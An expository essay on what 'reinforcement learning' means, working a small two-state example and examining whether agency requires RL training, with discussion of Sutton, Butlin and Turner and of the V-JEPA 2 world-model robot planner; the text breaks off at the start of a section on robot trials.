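# Reinforcement learning as a problem and as a family of training algorithms

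## What "reinforcement learning" names: a problem, a set of methods and a field

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go, controllers for four-legged robots, and chatbots that answer the way people prefer. The word "reinforcement" comes from experimental psychology. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, trace it to studies of animals, where it means an event that follows a response and makes the animal more likely to repeat the response in the same situation. The psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the principle in 1911 as the "Law of Effect". Early AI researchers borrowed the term, and its connection to animal behavior has been loose ever since.

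"Reinforcement learning" names a kind of problem, a set of methods for solving it, and the academic field that studies both. The problem and the methods don't always occur together. Someone can solve a small problem of this kind with a pencil, without running any learning algorithm, and someone else can copy the solution. Engineers also run reinforcement learning algorithms on systems that produce one answer, receive one score and stop, which involves hardly any acting over time. The difference matters for a common claim in debates about AI safety, that agency requires reinforcement learning. Agency here means choosing actions over many steps, in response to results, to bring about some outcome. The claim is close to a tautology if "reinforcement learning" means the problem, but if it means the methods, the claim is about how people must build such systems, and it could be false.

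### The problem

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the subject, has a separate name for the problem: sequential decision making. A system acts repeatedly, its actions change what happens next, and rewards score the outcome. The literature's word for the system is "agent", which implies nothing more than that it does the choosing; its environment is whatever responds. The standard formal version is the Markov decision process, which has four parts:

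- a set of states, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions for each state;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a), a number that scores action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy points out that this assumption loses no generality, since one can always enlarge the state to include the entire past. Often the agent sees only part of the state, as when a robot in a maze sees the corridor in front of it, so it has to act on some record of what it has observed so far.

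A policy, written π, is any rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A lookup table is a policy, and so is a neural network or a search procedure. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is its expected return:

V_π(s₀) = E( r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … )

The problem is to find a policy that makes this number as large as possible. In many treatments, each reward is also multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. This keeps the sum finite when an episode can go on forever. If the episode's length is finite and known, γ can be 1.

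This definition does not include training. Murphy's notation makes this clear by separating two rules. The policy picks actions using adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a second rule changes those parameters based on experience, on a slower time scale. The objective scores the actions the policy picks, so a policy written by hand and never changed has a value in the same sense as one produced by a month of training.

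*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the field for having a canonical mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no canonical model of an agent. Abel and his colleagues think it would be a mistake to use a popular learning algorithm such as Q-learning as that model, because Q-learning is only one example of the logic that could sit inside an agent, while the Markov decision process describes a whole family of problems. They want to correct this asymmetry, but it is useful for distinguishing the problem from the methods, because the field's basic formal model doesn't specify what is inside the agent.

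### A small example

The following problem is small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, S (the start) and M (the middle), and two choices in each.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | short | 1 | the episode ends |
| S | long | 0 | state M |
| M | steady | 4 | the episode ends |
| M | gamble | 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | the episode ends |

There is no discounting. Given the table, we can solve the problem by working backwards from the end. In M, "steady" is worth 4 and "gamble" is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, so the best choice is "steady" and being in M is worth 4. In S, "short" is worth 1 and "long" is worth 0 plus the value of M, which is 4. So the best policy is "long", then "steady", and its value is 4. This procedure is called dynamic programming. Abel and colleagues cite the classic results that every Markov decision process has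 at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness, and that dynamic programming can find one.

That calculation was an example of planning, which means choosing actions by working out their predicted consequences before acting. It used a table of what the rewards would be and involved no learning, with no episodes, no parameters and no rewards actually received.

For any policy in this problem, the expected return is 1 + 3pq, where p is the probability of choosing "long" in S and q is the probability of choosing "steady" in M. Always choosing "short" gives 1, always choosing "long" and then "steady" gives 4, and tossing a fair coin at both states gives 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75. If the system always gambles in M, q is 0 and "long" has no advantage over "short". The problem is sequential because how good the first action is depends on what the same system will do later.

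The answer also depends on the objective. With a discount factor γ, the reward of 4 arrives one step later and counts as 4γ from S, so "short" becomes the better choice when γ falls below 0.25. Expected return also does not account for risk. "Short" gives a reward of 1 for certain, while "long" and then "gamble" gives nothing nine times in ten, but both have an expected return of 1, so the definition ranks them equally. The reward hypothesis says that a single reward signal can express every goal. Abel and colleagues report that it holds exactly when a person's preferences satisfy five axioms, four of them the classic axioms of expected utility theory. The formal setting is very broad, but one axiom requires a definite ranking of any two experiences, however unlike, and another excludes some attitudes to risk that many people seem to have.

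### Learning the answer from reward

Without the table, the system can still act and receive rewards, but it isn't told what reward "steady" gives or how often "gamble" wins. Sutton and Barto, in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of noughts and crosses against a fallible opponent. Dynamic programming can compute the best play, but only from a complete description of the opponent, including the probability of each move in each position. No such description exists for most problems of practical interest, so the system has to get the information by acting, as a player learns about an opponent by playing.

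A reinforcement learning update is a change to a system's parameters, computed from the rewards that followed the system's actions. Two families of rules for computing these changes recur throughout the subject.

Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state and action. The number is a running estimate of the return that follows from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the rule moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

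Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward that just arrived, s′ is the new state, and "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions available there (zero if the episode is over). The step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.5, all four estimates start at zero, and the system happens to choose "long" and "steady" in its first episode. The step from S to M earns nothing, and every estimate in M is still zero, so Q(S, long) stays at 0. The step out of M earns 4, so Q(M, steady) moves halfway there, to 2. In a second episode with the same choices, the best estimate in M is now 2, so Q(S, long) rises to 1. The reward affects the estimate for S one episode later than the estimate for M because each episode carries its effect back only one step. Q(M, steady) then moves halfway from 2 to 4, to 3. A third episode would bring the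 two estimates to 2 and 3.5, and a fourth to 2.75 and 3.75. Both approach 4, the value given by the backward calculation.

The choices in those episodes were lucky. If the first episode had been "short" instead, Q(S, short) would be 0.5 and every other estimate would be zero. A system that always takes the action with the highest estimate would then choose "short" forever, collecting 1 each time and never visiting M. To find out that "long" is better, it has to try an action that currently has a lower estimate. Sutton and Barto call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and they note that it does not arise in supervised learning as people usually define it. Barto and Dietterich argue that exploration is unavoidable because "better" is a relative property, so a search for the better of two options must examine both. Someone looking up a name in a telephone directory, by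 contrast, can recognise the right entry on sight.

Chance can also push the estimates the wrong way. If the first gamble wins, Q(M, gamble) jumps from 0 to 5, above the true value of "steady", and it takes a few losing gambles to bring it down. Someone with the table never has this problem, because the table gives the 0.1.

Policy gradient methods, the other family, adjust the policy directly and need no estimates of this kind. For example, each action in a state can have a number, called its preference, with the probability of choosing the action proportional to e raised to that number. Actions with equal preferences are equally likely. The method then works out how a small increase in each preference would change the expected return, and moves every preference in the direction that raises the return.

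All choices start at 50/50. The average return after "short" is 1. The average return after "long" is 2.5, because in M the system is equally likely to choose "steady", which returns 4, or "gamble", which returns 1 on average. At even odds, the probability of "long" rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of increase in its preference (in general, the probability times one minus the probability). So the gradient on the preference for "long" is 0.25 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.375. The gradient on the preference for "steady" in M is also 0.375, because half the episodes reach M and the difference in return there is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 3. As both probabilities rise, the expected return rises from 1.75 towards 4.

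The two methods assign different values to "long" at this stage. The policy gradient uses 2.5, the average return under the system's current policy. Q-learning's estimate moves toward 4, because its target uses the value of the best available action in M, whether or not the system has been choosing it.

That calculation still used the true averages, but a learning system has only a log of what happened. The following log holds forty episodes from a system that chose at random, 50/50, in both states. The counts match the probabilities exactly, which requires at least forty episodes because a winning gamble has a probability of one in forty. The last column shows how far each kind of episode pushes the preference for "long" under the simplest policy gradient rule. That rule subtracts the average return from the episode's return, then multiplies the result by 0.5 if the system chose "long" and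 by −0.5 if it chose "short".

| Episodes | What happened | Return | Push on "long", per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | short | 1 | +0.375 |
| 10 | long, steady | 4 | +1.125 |
| 1 | long, gamble, win | 10 | +4.125 |
| 9 | long, gamble, loss | 0 | −0.875 |

The returns add up to 70, a mean of 1.75 per episode. The pushes average 0.375, the same as the exact gradient, but only the average over many episodes is a reliable guide. Nine episodes push the system away from "long", the correct first action, because a bad gamble followed it and the rule assigns an episode's whole return to every action in that episode. The strongest push comes from the one lucky win, which also strengthens "gamble".

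Learning by trial and error loses reward along the way. The usual measure of this loss is regret, which Murphy defines as the shortfall against a policy chosen with full knowledge of the problem. The best policy would have earned an expected 160 over forty episodes. The logged total is 70, so the regret is 90.

One can also use the same forty episodes to count how often each action led to each result. "Steady" gave a reward of 4 every time, and "gamble" won once in ten. These counts form a small world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. Working backwards through the model selects "long" and then "steady", without any reinforcement learning update. Sutton and Barto suggest much the same for noughts and crosses, where one could estimate the opponent's habits from play and then apply dynamic programming. They add that this is not so different from some of the reinforcement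 learning methods in their book.

Conversely, a reinforcement learning update can run where there is no sequential problem. Suppose we delete state M from the example and let "long" end the episode at once with a random reward: 4 half of the time, 10 one time in twenty, and otherwise nothing. The average reward is still 2.5, but the setting is no longer sequential, because there is only one choice and no later situation for it to affect. The policy gradient rule for "long" uses only the action and the return, and neither has changed, so every push in the table stays exactly the same. Nobody could tell from the update alone whether the problem was sequential.

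### How writers use the term

The main definitions in the literature differ considerably, and some are not entirely self-consistent.

Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning by the problem, but they also use a criterion about method to decide what to exclude. They count any method "well suited to solving that problem" as a reinforcement learning method. Taken literally, this includes the backward calculation, and they do list dynamic programming among their book's three elementary solution methods, although they call it a planning method that assumes full knowledge of the problem. Yet the problem they have in mind is a *learning* problem, in which an agent must try actions to discover which ones yield reward. They also say that reinforcement learning, as they mean it, involves learning while interacting with the environment. They leave out evolutionary methods for that reason, although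 others have used those methods to solve problems of this type.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their early survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, also define it as a problem, but they include trial and error in the definition. The problem is the one facing an agent that "learns behavior through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". By this definition, only someone who lacks the table of payoffs faces a reinforcement learning problem, even though the rewards and transitions are the same for someone who has it. Much of the disagreement over whether planning counts as reinforcement learning is about whether ignorance of the environment is part of the problem or just a circumstance in which people happen to encounter it.

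Murphy instead defines the term as "a class of methods" for sequential decision tasks. This is the cleanest usage because it gives the problem and the methods separate names. The class is still wide, since the overview covers computing the best policy from a known model, planning at the moment of decision, imitating recorded behaviour and using language models as policies, under the heading of reinforcement learning or its neighbouring topics. A reader who knows only that a system falls within that list can infer little about whether rewards ever changed its parameters.

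Barto and Dietterich distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning by the kind of feedback available. In supervised learning, a system learns to reproduce answers that someone supplies. Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody can supply the answers but somebody can score attempts. Their introductory example is a person walking around with a mobile phone to find a good signal. The meter shows the signal strength at the current spot but not where to go next. In the simplest form of the example, the aim is only to find the best location, so they apply the term to a search that need not involve a sequence of dependent decisions. They treat sequential problems as an extension.

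Their chapter also shows that any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by treating a small error as a large reward, though they see no good reason to do so, because it makes the task harder. The reverse is not possible in general. Supervised learning tries to reconstruct the function that assigns answers to inputs, whereas reinforcement learning tries to find the one input with the highest reward without being told which it is.

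Some writers on AI alignment stretch the term further still. Some use it for a way of stating a task rather than a technique, since once "do this well" has been framed as maximising a number, any optimiser that works on it will do. Others apply it even more broadly, to all training in which the algorithm receives its objective as numerical feedback, which makes supervised learning a special case. By that standard, a model that learned only to predict the next word has undergone reinforcement learning, and the claim that agency requires reinforcement learning excludes almost nothing. Others on the same forums would restrict the term to cases where nobody knows the right output, even afterwards, and the system therefore has to explore. That definition excludes both the backward calculation and next-word prediction.

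In *Three seasons of RL*, Lambert and Gilbert distinguish three uses of the term in public discussion: as a metaphor, a tool and a framework. In the years after Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, reinforcement learning was a metaphor for general intelligence. With the rise of language models, it became a tool, one of several methods for improving an existing system. As a framework, it describes anything that acts on the world and adapts to the results. People use the term this way when they say that a video recommender "reinforces" its users' habits, even if the recommender doesn't run a reinforcement learning algorithm. Two people can disagree about progress in reinforcement learning without disagreeing about any experiment if one means the tool and the other means the metaphor. Abel and colleagues want the field to become the scientific study of agents in general, including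 agents that never settle on a solution and agents without a reward signal.

### Four questions to ask of any system

To understand a particular system, it is more useful to ask about it directly than to settle the correct definition of reinforcement learning, which would not tell us what the system is like. Is its setting sequential, so that its actions change the situations it encounters later? Were its parameters updated using rewards, using answers to copy, or not at all? What is in its training history, meaning everything that shaped the parameters, including who or what produced the data? What does it compute at run time when choosing?

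The small example already gives different combinations of answers.

| System | Sequential? | What updated the parameters | Training history | At run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward calculation | Yes | Nothing; it has none | None; a person wrote the table | Works out consequences |
| Q-learning | Yes | Reinforcement learning updates | Its own episodes | Looks up the highest estimate |
| Policy gradient with M deleted | No | Reinforcement learning updates | Its own episodes | Draws from stored probabilities |
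| Copying "long" in S and "steady" in M | Yes | Supervised learning | Two answers from another source | Looks up the answer |

The first, second and fourth of these systems can end up with the same policy. Anyone watching them act would then see "long" followed by "steady" every time and could not tell them apart.

The copying system is the reason to ask separately about training history. The two answers it copies might come from the backward calculation, in which case no reinforcement learning update occurred at any point, or from the finished Q-learning system. The copying procedure and the resulting parameters are the same in both cases, but in the second case the answers exist only because another system learned from rewards over many episodes. Whether the copying system was then trained without reinforcement learning depends on whether one is asking about the last update or the whole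 history.

Run-time computation also varies independently of training. The person who did the backward calculation could write the result, "long" and "steady", on a card, and a system that reads the card would act just as well without predicting anything. Conversely, a system could learn the payoffs from experience and still work backwards through them at every decision. If the payoff for "steady" dropped from 4 to 0.5 and somebody corrected the table, a system that works backwards would gamble in M and would value "long" and "short" equally, at 1. The system that reads the card would keep choosing "long" and "steady", for a return of 0.5, until someone wrote a new card.

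## Five meanings of "agency requires reinforcement learning"

"Agency requires reinforcement learning" can be a claim about the situation a system is in, how people trained it, or the behavior that such training tends to produce. It has at least five meanings, and evidence against one is often not evidence against the others.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | An agent must face a sequential decision problem. | An agent whose choices never affect its later situations. |
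| Task training | Reinforcement learning updates must have trained the agent on the task it performs. | One agent that never received such an update on its task. |
| History | Such updates must occur somewhere in the agent's training history. | One agent with no such update in its own training or in whatever produced its data. |
| Capability | Above some level of skill or length of task, developers need such updates in practice. | A system above that level that developers built without them at a bearable cost. |
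| Tendency | Of two equally capable systems, the one with more of this training is more goal-directed. | Comparisons of equally capable systems that find no such difference. |

The setting claim is close to a tautology, because agency, as defined here, already includes choosing actions over many steps. The claim could be false only under another definition. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), a philosophy article, offers one in which the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. A system that makes only one choice could have that ability. If state M is deleted from the small example, a program that predicts an average of 2.5 from "long" and 1 from "short", and picks accordingly, would seem to qualify.

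The task-training claim is much easier to refute, because one counterexample is enough. The backward calculation picks "long" and then "steady" without any update. Someone may reasonably find a two-step problem too small to show agency, but a larger example would be the same kind of evidence.

One counterexample would also refute the history claim, but finding one requires tracing where the training data came from and deciding whose learning counts. Animal brains may do something like reinforcement learning. If that counts, reinforcement learning is in the history of every model that learned from human text and every program that a human wrote, including the backward calculation. Nothing people build could then be a counterexample, so the claim is informative about AI development only if it is restricted to updates in artificial systems.

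Defenders of the capability claim need to state a threshold in advance, since otherwise they can raise it after each counterexample. Their reasoning is that supervised learning needs somebody to supply the answers, and for some tasks nobody has them. In one online exchange, a proponent challenged readers to build a superhuman player for a newly invented chess variant, in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, without laboriously writing strategy rules by hand. The only way the proponent could think of was to let a program learn from rewards by playing itself. Another participant answered that one could take a chess engine from before 2017, edit the rules and lower the point values of two pieces, and the proponent conceded that the example was bad. The proponent's other example, founding a company on a new idea and running it for years, is harder to answer this way, because business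 has no rulebook that a search program could use.

The tendency claim compares systems, so a single example does not count for or against it, whether the example is a goal-directed system built with reinforcement learning or an agent built without it.

### How a definition turns into a claim about training

People rarely write out the argument that leads from the first of these claims to the next two, but it goes roughly as follows:

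1. Any method that solves sequential decision problems is a reinforcement learning method.
2. An agent, by definition, deals with a sequential decision problem.
3. So every agent uses reinforcement learning.
4. Reinforcement learning means changing a system's parameters according to the rewards it received.
5. So every agent owes its abilities to such changes, and a system without them is not an agent.

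Step 1 is close to Sutton and Barto's textbook definition, and step 4 is how most engineers would explain the term. Both uses are normal, but the term changes meaning between steps 3 and 4, so step 5 does not follow. The backward calculation counts as reinforcement learning in step 3, where it supports the argument, but it is a counterexample to step 5.

Using one meaning throughout removes the problem, but the argument then no longer supports the interesting conclusion. If "reinforcement learning" always refers to the setting, the conclusion is only that agents face sequential decisions, which implies nothing about how they were trained. If it always refers to updates, step 1 is false, because dynamic programming solves sequential decision problems without such updates.

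Some people openly make the claim about algorithms. In the philosophy talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada states on a slide that reinforcement learning algorithms "Are the Basis for Agency in Artificial Systems". Because Sripada specifies algorithms, the statement isn't true by definition, but it could still describe only how companies currently train their leading systems. That description may well be right, but it wouldn't show that other training methods can't produce agency.

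### Sutton on goals

Sutton believes that large language models are the wrong starting point for AI, and his reasons involve several of these claims. In a podcast interview, *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), he called having a goal the essence of intelligence and denied that language models have one. When Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world: "if you predict them, you don't influence them."

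That argument from the setting is correct about training a base model, because the next word in a training document is the same whatever the model predicted. But it is not correct about a model in use, since each word the model produces becomes part of the text it continues from, and a command it writes can delete a file.

Sutton also made an exception for mathematics. When Patel mentioned the model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that such systems "can have a goal to find the proof". He compared mathematics to standard planning, where the consequences can be computed, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. So he does not rule out that a language model could have a goal.

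Much of Sutton's objection concerns what happens after training. He wants a system to change when something unexpected happens to it, and he said that language models don't. Patel objected that a model working on a maths problem will notice that its approach is wrong and start again with another, but Sutton was not persuaded. By his standard, a policy with fixed parameters falls short even if reinforcement learning produced all of them. He requires learning that never stops, which is none of the five claims above.

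He doesn't think most learning comes from reward, either. The agent he described to Patel has a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component and a model of what its actions lead to. It learns the model from everything it senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, a more generous verdict than the "dead end" in the title of Patel's episode.

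Patel once stretched the term in the opposite direction, describing next-token training as "very short-horizon RL" because the model guesses a token and the actual token turns out to be different. However, the feedback is the correct token rather than a score, and the guess does not affect the text that follows. If the term is used this broadly, no language model could be a counterexample to the history claim.

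### Butlin on what is enough for agency

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, assumes that agency takes a range of forms and argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for the minimal form. He adds that systems which use a model of the environment to search forward can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. Both claims attribute some form of agency to reinforcement learning systems of some kind, without implying that other systems lack it. Acting for reasons also depends on forward search, which a system can do at run time even if rewards never changed its parameters.

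An earlier paper, Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), goes further and defends the view that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. Both kinds satisfy the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Butlin argues that they differ because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning their value as a means to something else, while supervised learning only improves the response to each individual input.

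The action "long" in the small example shows what he means. It gives no reward itself and is worth choosing only because it leads to M. Q-learning raised its estimate of "long" for that reason, while the system that copied Q-learning's answers only received "long" as the action to take in S.

But those two systems can end up with the same policy and behave identically. If only one of them is an agent, then agency depends partly on a system's past. That view is coherent, and no experiment on the two systems' behavior could refute it. For the same reason, it doesn't help predict what the copying system will do.

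Butlin's reason also doesn't apply to every use of reinforcement learning algorithms. Deleting M leaves the policy gradient update unchanged, but then no output is a means to any later choice. Sensitivity to instrumental value in his sense requires a sequential setting as well as an update.

### Two mistaken inferences

The argument from definition ends with the inference that a system not trained by reinforcement learning is not an agent. A parallel inference is that a system trained by reinforcement learning seeks reward. Both go from how a system's parameters were produced to what the system computes when it acts.

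The backward calculation is a counterexample to the first inference. It has no parameters to update and only computes which choices earn the most reward.

A policy gradient system is a counterexample to the second meaning. Suppose training stops when the probabilities of "long" and "steady" have both reached 0.95, for an expected return of about 3.71. If the payoff of "steady" then falls from 4 to 0.5, the system keeps acting as before and earns about 0.55 per episode, although "short" would earn 1. It stores preferences for actions and has no representation of reward, so changing the rewards after training does not change what it does.

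If the updates start again, they lower the probability of "long", because it now returns 0.525 on average, which is less than 1, and the system drifts towards "short". The policy and its learning rule together do respond to reward. The word "agent" can refer to that combination or to the stored policy alone, and people who disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces reward seekers sometimes use the word in different senses.

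The inference also holds for some designs. A Q-learning system compares estimates of future reward each time it chooses, so it can fairly be said to pursue reward as it estimates it. It may still do badly, like the system that never tried "long" and settled for 1. A large neural network could also learn to represent its reward and aim for it. Some writers expect training to push capable models that way, since a model that aimed for a high score would presumably get a higher one. This is possible, but it has to be established for each network individually.

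### Turner's objection to the word "agent"

*Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (Turner, 2023) attributes some of this confusion to vocabulary. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, accepted throughout his doctorate in reinforcement learning theory that reinforcement learning tends to create agents and supervised learning doesn't. He later concluded that the main support for this idea was the field's habit of calling whatever it trains an "agent". Researchers already did this in 1995, before the era of deep learning, so the name cannot reflect a discovery about which algorithms produce planning inside large neural networks. Turner recommends saying "policy" until someone has found out how the policy works.

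He then asks which training process is more likely to produce internal planning in a fixed architecture, such as a 48-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. He thinks the word has obscured this question. Anyone who answers "reinforcement learning" should be able to explain why policy gradient updates would build up planning when next-word prediction would not.

One commenter called the proposal needlessly pedantic and a losing fight, since "agent" is a correct technical term within the field. The commenter added that designers intend these systems to seek reward, even if they sometimes fail. That fairly describes the designers' intention, but a policy can fulfil it without computing anything about reward. Another commenter thought Turner hadn't gone far enough. A policy is only a function, and what might be an agent is a running system that repeatedly calls the function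 and carries out its outputs. If so, even a complete record of the training would omit part of what determines whether there is an agent.

Turner still leans towards a weak form of the tendency claim, though he doesn't give most of the evidence much weight. One piece of evidence is that people use reinforcement learning for video games and robots, which are tasks that look autonomous. It can also strengthen behavior that nobody could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but he regards this as just training signal in more situations. The policy's current behavior often determines its later training data, and he suspects that this matters, though his thoughts on it are vague. Humans are sometimes agentic and seem to learn in a similar way, which he counts as some evidence. Overall, he guesses that reinforcement learning is "a way of tying together pretrained cognition into agentic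 goal pursuit". He doesn't think it is much more dangerous than other ways of updating a network, and he warns that a model trained only on prediction could seek power too.

A commenter who probably disagreed about the danger also pointed out that a fair comparison is hard to make. Replacing reinforcement learning with another method changes what the system can do, so a difference in goal-directedness may come from a difference in capability. The tendency claim therefore has to specify equal capability, which makes experiments on it difficult to design.

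### Sparse reward

Another reply to Turner's post gives the kind of explanation he asked for. Supervised learning judges each output in detail. Reinforcement learning often gives one score after a long series of actions, which puts fewer constraints on what the system learns. To get any reward, the system has to learn behavior that is rewarded only later, and internal representations of goals are useful for that. When a model learns by prediction, a goal that interferes with predicting the next token makes the model do worse on the next example, and training removes it.

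The difference in detail is very large. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that one token carries at most about 16 bits of information, or about 11 once a model knows how common each token is. A text of 100,000 tokens could therefore supply up to about 1.1 million bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that reinforcement learning supplies one bit, pass or fail, for a whole attempt of similar length.

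For example, a task with forty yes-or-no choices has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of choices. A demonstration specifies one of them, while a pass/fail reward accepts every sequence that passes, including ones the designers never considered and would not have approved.

The argument is limited, however, because if only one sequence passes, a system that starts by guessing will need about a trillion attempts to see its first reward. In practice, sparse reward can train a system only when something else has already narrowed the search, as when a model has learned from human text and often gets the answer right. The system then starts from behavior that people have largely shaped, and reward selects among its variations. This fits Turner's phrase about tying together existing abilities better than it fits the idea of goals forming from nothing. Bit counts are also a poor guide to how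 much training can change. If the number of bits were decisive, one would expect supervised training on the same attempts to be orders of magnitude more efficient than policy gradients, but *How Can LLM RL Work* observes that it is not.

Reinforcement learning does not require sparse feedback either. Designers can reward every step, and can even choose rewards that make the updates match those of supervised learning. The commenter accepts that the greater freedom is not fundamental to the training process. If the argument is right, the tendency claim is really about sparse and delayed reward, and training that scores each step closely should show the effect much less.

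### The exploration criterion

One participant in the online alignment debates would reserve the term "reinforcement learning" for cases where some outputs are better than others but nobody knows the right one, even afterwards, so the system has to explore. This definition covers programs that learn a board game by playing themselves and systems that learn to control a body on unpredictable terrain, but not base models.

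The proposal is meant to capture a difference in predictability. Before running a base model, people can foresee that it will probably continue a prompt that looks like internet text the way such text usually continues. They can also foresee that a game-playing program that learned by exploring will tend to win, but in most positions they have almost no idea which move it will make. For someone concerned about safety, that difference may matter more than whether the word "agent" applies.

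The criterion does not match any of the five claims. It includes the version of the small example without M, where a system has to try "long" to find out what reward it gives, even though the choice leads to nothing further. It is also an imperfect guide to predictability. In the chess variant, an old engine with edited rules never learned from a reward, but the people who edited it could not predict which moves it would make.

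## Planning with a learned world model: V-JEPA 2 and game simulators written by language models

The backward calculation solves the small example without any reinforcement learning update, but only because a person wrote down every payoff, which nobody can do for a robot arm reaching for a cup. An alternative is to train a world model on recordings to predict what each action will lead to, and then search through its predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC, a system from Meta's research lab FAIR, controls real robot arms this way, and no stage of its training used a reward.

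### Training on video and robot recordings

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained *V-JEPA 2* in two stages. The first stage produces an encoder, a network with up to a billion parameters that turns video into lists of numbers called representations. The team hid patches of each clip in more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube. The encoder processes the visible patches, and a second network predicts the representations of the hidden ones. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target representations from the whole clip. Predicting representations instead of pixels allows the model to leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, and keep the path of a moving object.

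The encoder alone is no use for control because its training included no actions. In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on recordings of people steering a Franka robot arm by remote control. The team used less than 62 hours of these recordings, from a public dataset called Droid, in four-second clips of 16 frames. Each action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper's position, orientation and opening change from one frame to the next. The predictor receives the frames and actions so far and predicts the representation of the next frame. The team also trained it to predict a further step from its own output.

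The recordings are "unlabelled", meaning the training used no rewards and no information about which task the operator was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded. The training included about 23,000 recorded attempts, some of them failures. The model can learn what happens when the gripper closes from a failed grasp as well as from a successful one, whereas a system trained to copy the operators would also copy their mistakes.

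V-JEPA 2 is a good candidate for a counterexample to both the history claim and the task-training claim. Its data came from people who made videos and people who steered robots. The team also selected YouTube clips with DINOv2, an image model that had itself learned without rewards. Assran and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning update at any stage, so any reinforcement learning in the system's history would have to have happened in human brains.

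### How the system chooses an action

A person gives the system a goal image, which is a picture of the scene as it should look afterwards. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. Encode the current camera frame and the goal image.
2. Draw 800 candidate actions at random from a bell curve for each of the seven numbers.
3. Predict the representation that would follow each candidate.
4. Score each candidate by the distance between its predicted representation and that of the goal.
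5. Keep the ten candidates with the smallest distance, and refit the center and width of the bell curves to those ten.
6. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 5, execute the action at the center of the curves.
7. Take a new camera frame and start again.

Steps 2 to 6 are the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure that Rubinstein published in 1997. The distance in step 4 is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers:

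distance(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

Here P is the predictor, a is the candidate action, s is the gripper's current state, and z and z_goal are the representations of the current frame and the goal image.

The same method solves the small example. The world model from the forty-episode log predicts 1 for "short", 4 for "long" then "steady", and 1 for "long" then "gamble". Suppose both choices start at 50/50 and the planner draws forty plans, typically twenty that start with "short", ten with "long" and "steady", and ten with "long" and "gamble". The ten best plans all choose "long" and "steady", so a single refit moves the probabilities of those two choices to 1. The planner only predicts the results of the forty plans, and it discards its probabilities after choosing an action, so this differs from learning from reward, though it looks very similar.

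Executing one action and then planning again, called model predictive control, keeps errors from building up. If the arm ends up slightly to the left of where the model predicted, the next camera frame shows its real position, and the next plan starts from there. In tests of simple reaching, individual moves often pointed somewhat in the wrong direction, but the gripper still got closer with every move and ended within 4 cm of its target.

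### Where the objective enters

The robot acts towards a goal even though its parameters were trained without any reward. Its objective is a goal image and the rule that a smaller distance is better, both supplied only at run time. The negative of the distance plays the role of reward in a Markov decision process. The design follows a proposal by Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, which *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) summarizes. A world model predicts the results of candidate actions, a separate cost module rates each predicted future, and a planner executes the first step of the best-rated plan before planning again.

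A new goal image changes the objective immediately without changing any parameters. Studying the trained network couldn't reveal which cup the robot is about to move, because the network doesn't contain that information. The planner also chooses actions for their consequences, which is the sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin says supervised learning lacks.

However, to have the robot pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the team gave it two intermediate images as well as the final one. The first showed the object in the gripper, the second showed it near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The team also fixed the number of steps for each image at four, ten and four. The planner searched only one action ahead.

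The small example shows how much this help can matter. A planner that looks one step ahead in S compares a reward of 1 for "short" with 0 for "long", and picks "short". If somebody tells it to get to M first and then collect reward, it picks "long" and then "steady", and earns 4. The intermediate images gave the robot the same kind of instruction. The robot chose its own movements over many steps in response to results, so it meets this report's definition of agency, but people had already worked out the order of the subtasks.

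### The robot trials

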